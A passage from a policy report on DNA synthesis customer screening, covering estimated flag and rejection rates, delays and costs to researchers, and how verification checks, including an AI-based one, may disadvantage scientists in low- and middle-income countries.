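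That correspondence also delays research. RAND Europe expects providers to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders under a legal requirement and to release 95% to 99% of those after review. Out of 10,000 orders, they would flag 50 to 400 but reject only about one to eleven. Honest scientists would therefore face delays much more often than refusals. DNA buyers told ARI that they often don't know what will trigger a flag or which documents will satisfy the provider, and that this uncertainty holds up their work. None of these studies measures how many days they lose.

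RAND Europe estimates that a legal requirement would reduce DNA orders in the EU by 0.6% because of higher prices, caution and research moving abroad. The costs would exceed the benefits only if more than 11% of research stopped or moved abroad. That is reassuring, but the analysis doesn't fully count longer-term effects on innovation. An abandoned project might have produced nothing or an important vaccine, and an average can hide the second possibility.

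### Laboratories in poorer countries

The customer checks work best for people who are easy to find online. A professor with a university web page and a long list of papers can clear them in minutes. A new researcher at a small institution may have neither and need to supply more evidence to buy the same DNA. According to the AI verification study, this could disproportionately affect scientists in low- and middle-income countries, who already have more trouble accessing biotechnology. In the study's tests, the checks were most accurate for European customers, possibly because English-language sources documented them better.

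No published figure shows how often providers refuse or delay customers in poorer countries compared with those elsewhere. Regulators could require companies to report refusals and delays by region, without naming customers, which would show whether customers in poorer countries face more of them.

Some proposals to speed up screening could widen the gap. ARI suggests giving screeners the list of American institutions already registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that their researchers could skip further checks. That would help a large American laboratory but not one in Uganda. A fairer version would also let trusted regional bodies vouch for institutions. Standard forms that list in advance the evidence every customer should send would also help, and IBBIS has already written some.

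Poorer countries also have little influence over the rules. Zakaria and colleagues note that some countries have no screening policy. If providers there later adopt a European or American standard to keep their customers, they will be following rules that other countries wrote. RAND Europe estimates that the benefits to the EU would rise by about half if companies extended European screening to customers elsewhere, with no matching increase in the EU's costs. Its analysis doesn't count the costs of the extra screening that providers and scientists outside the EU would bear.
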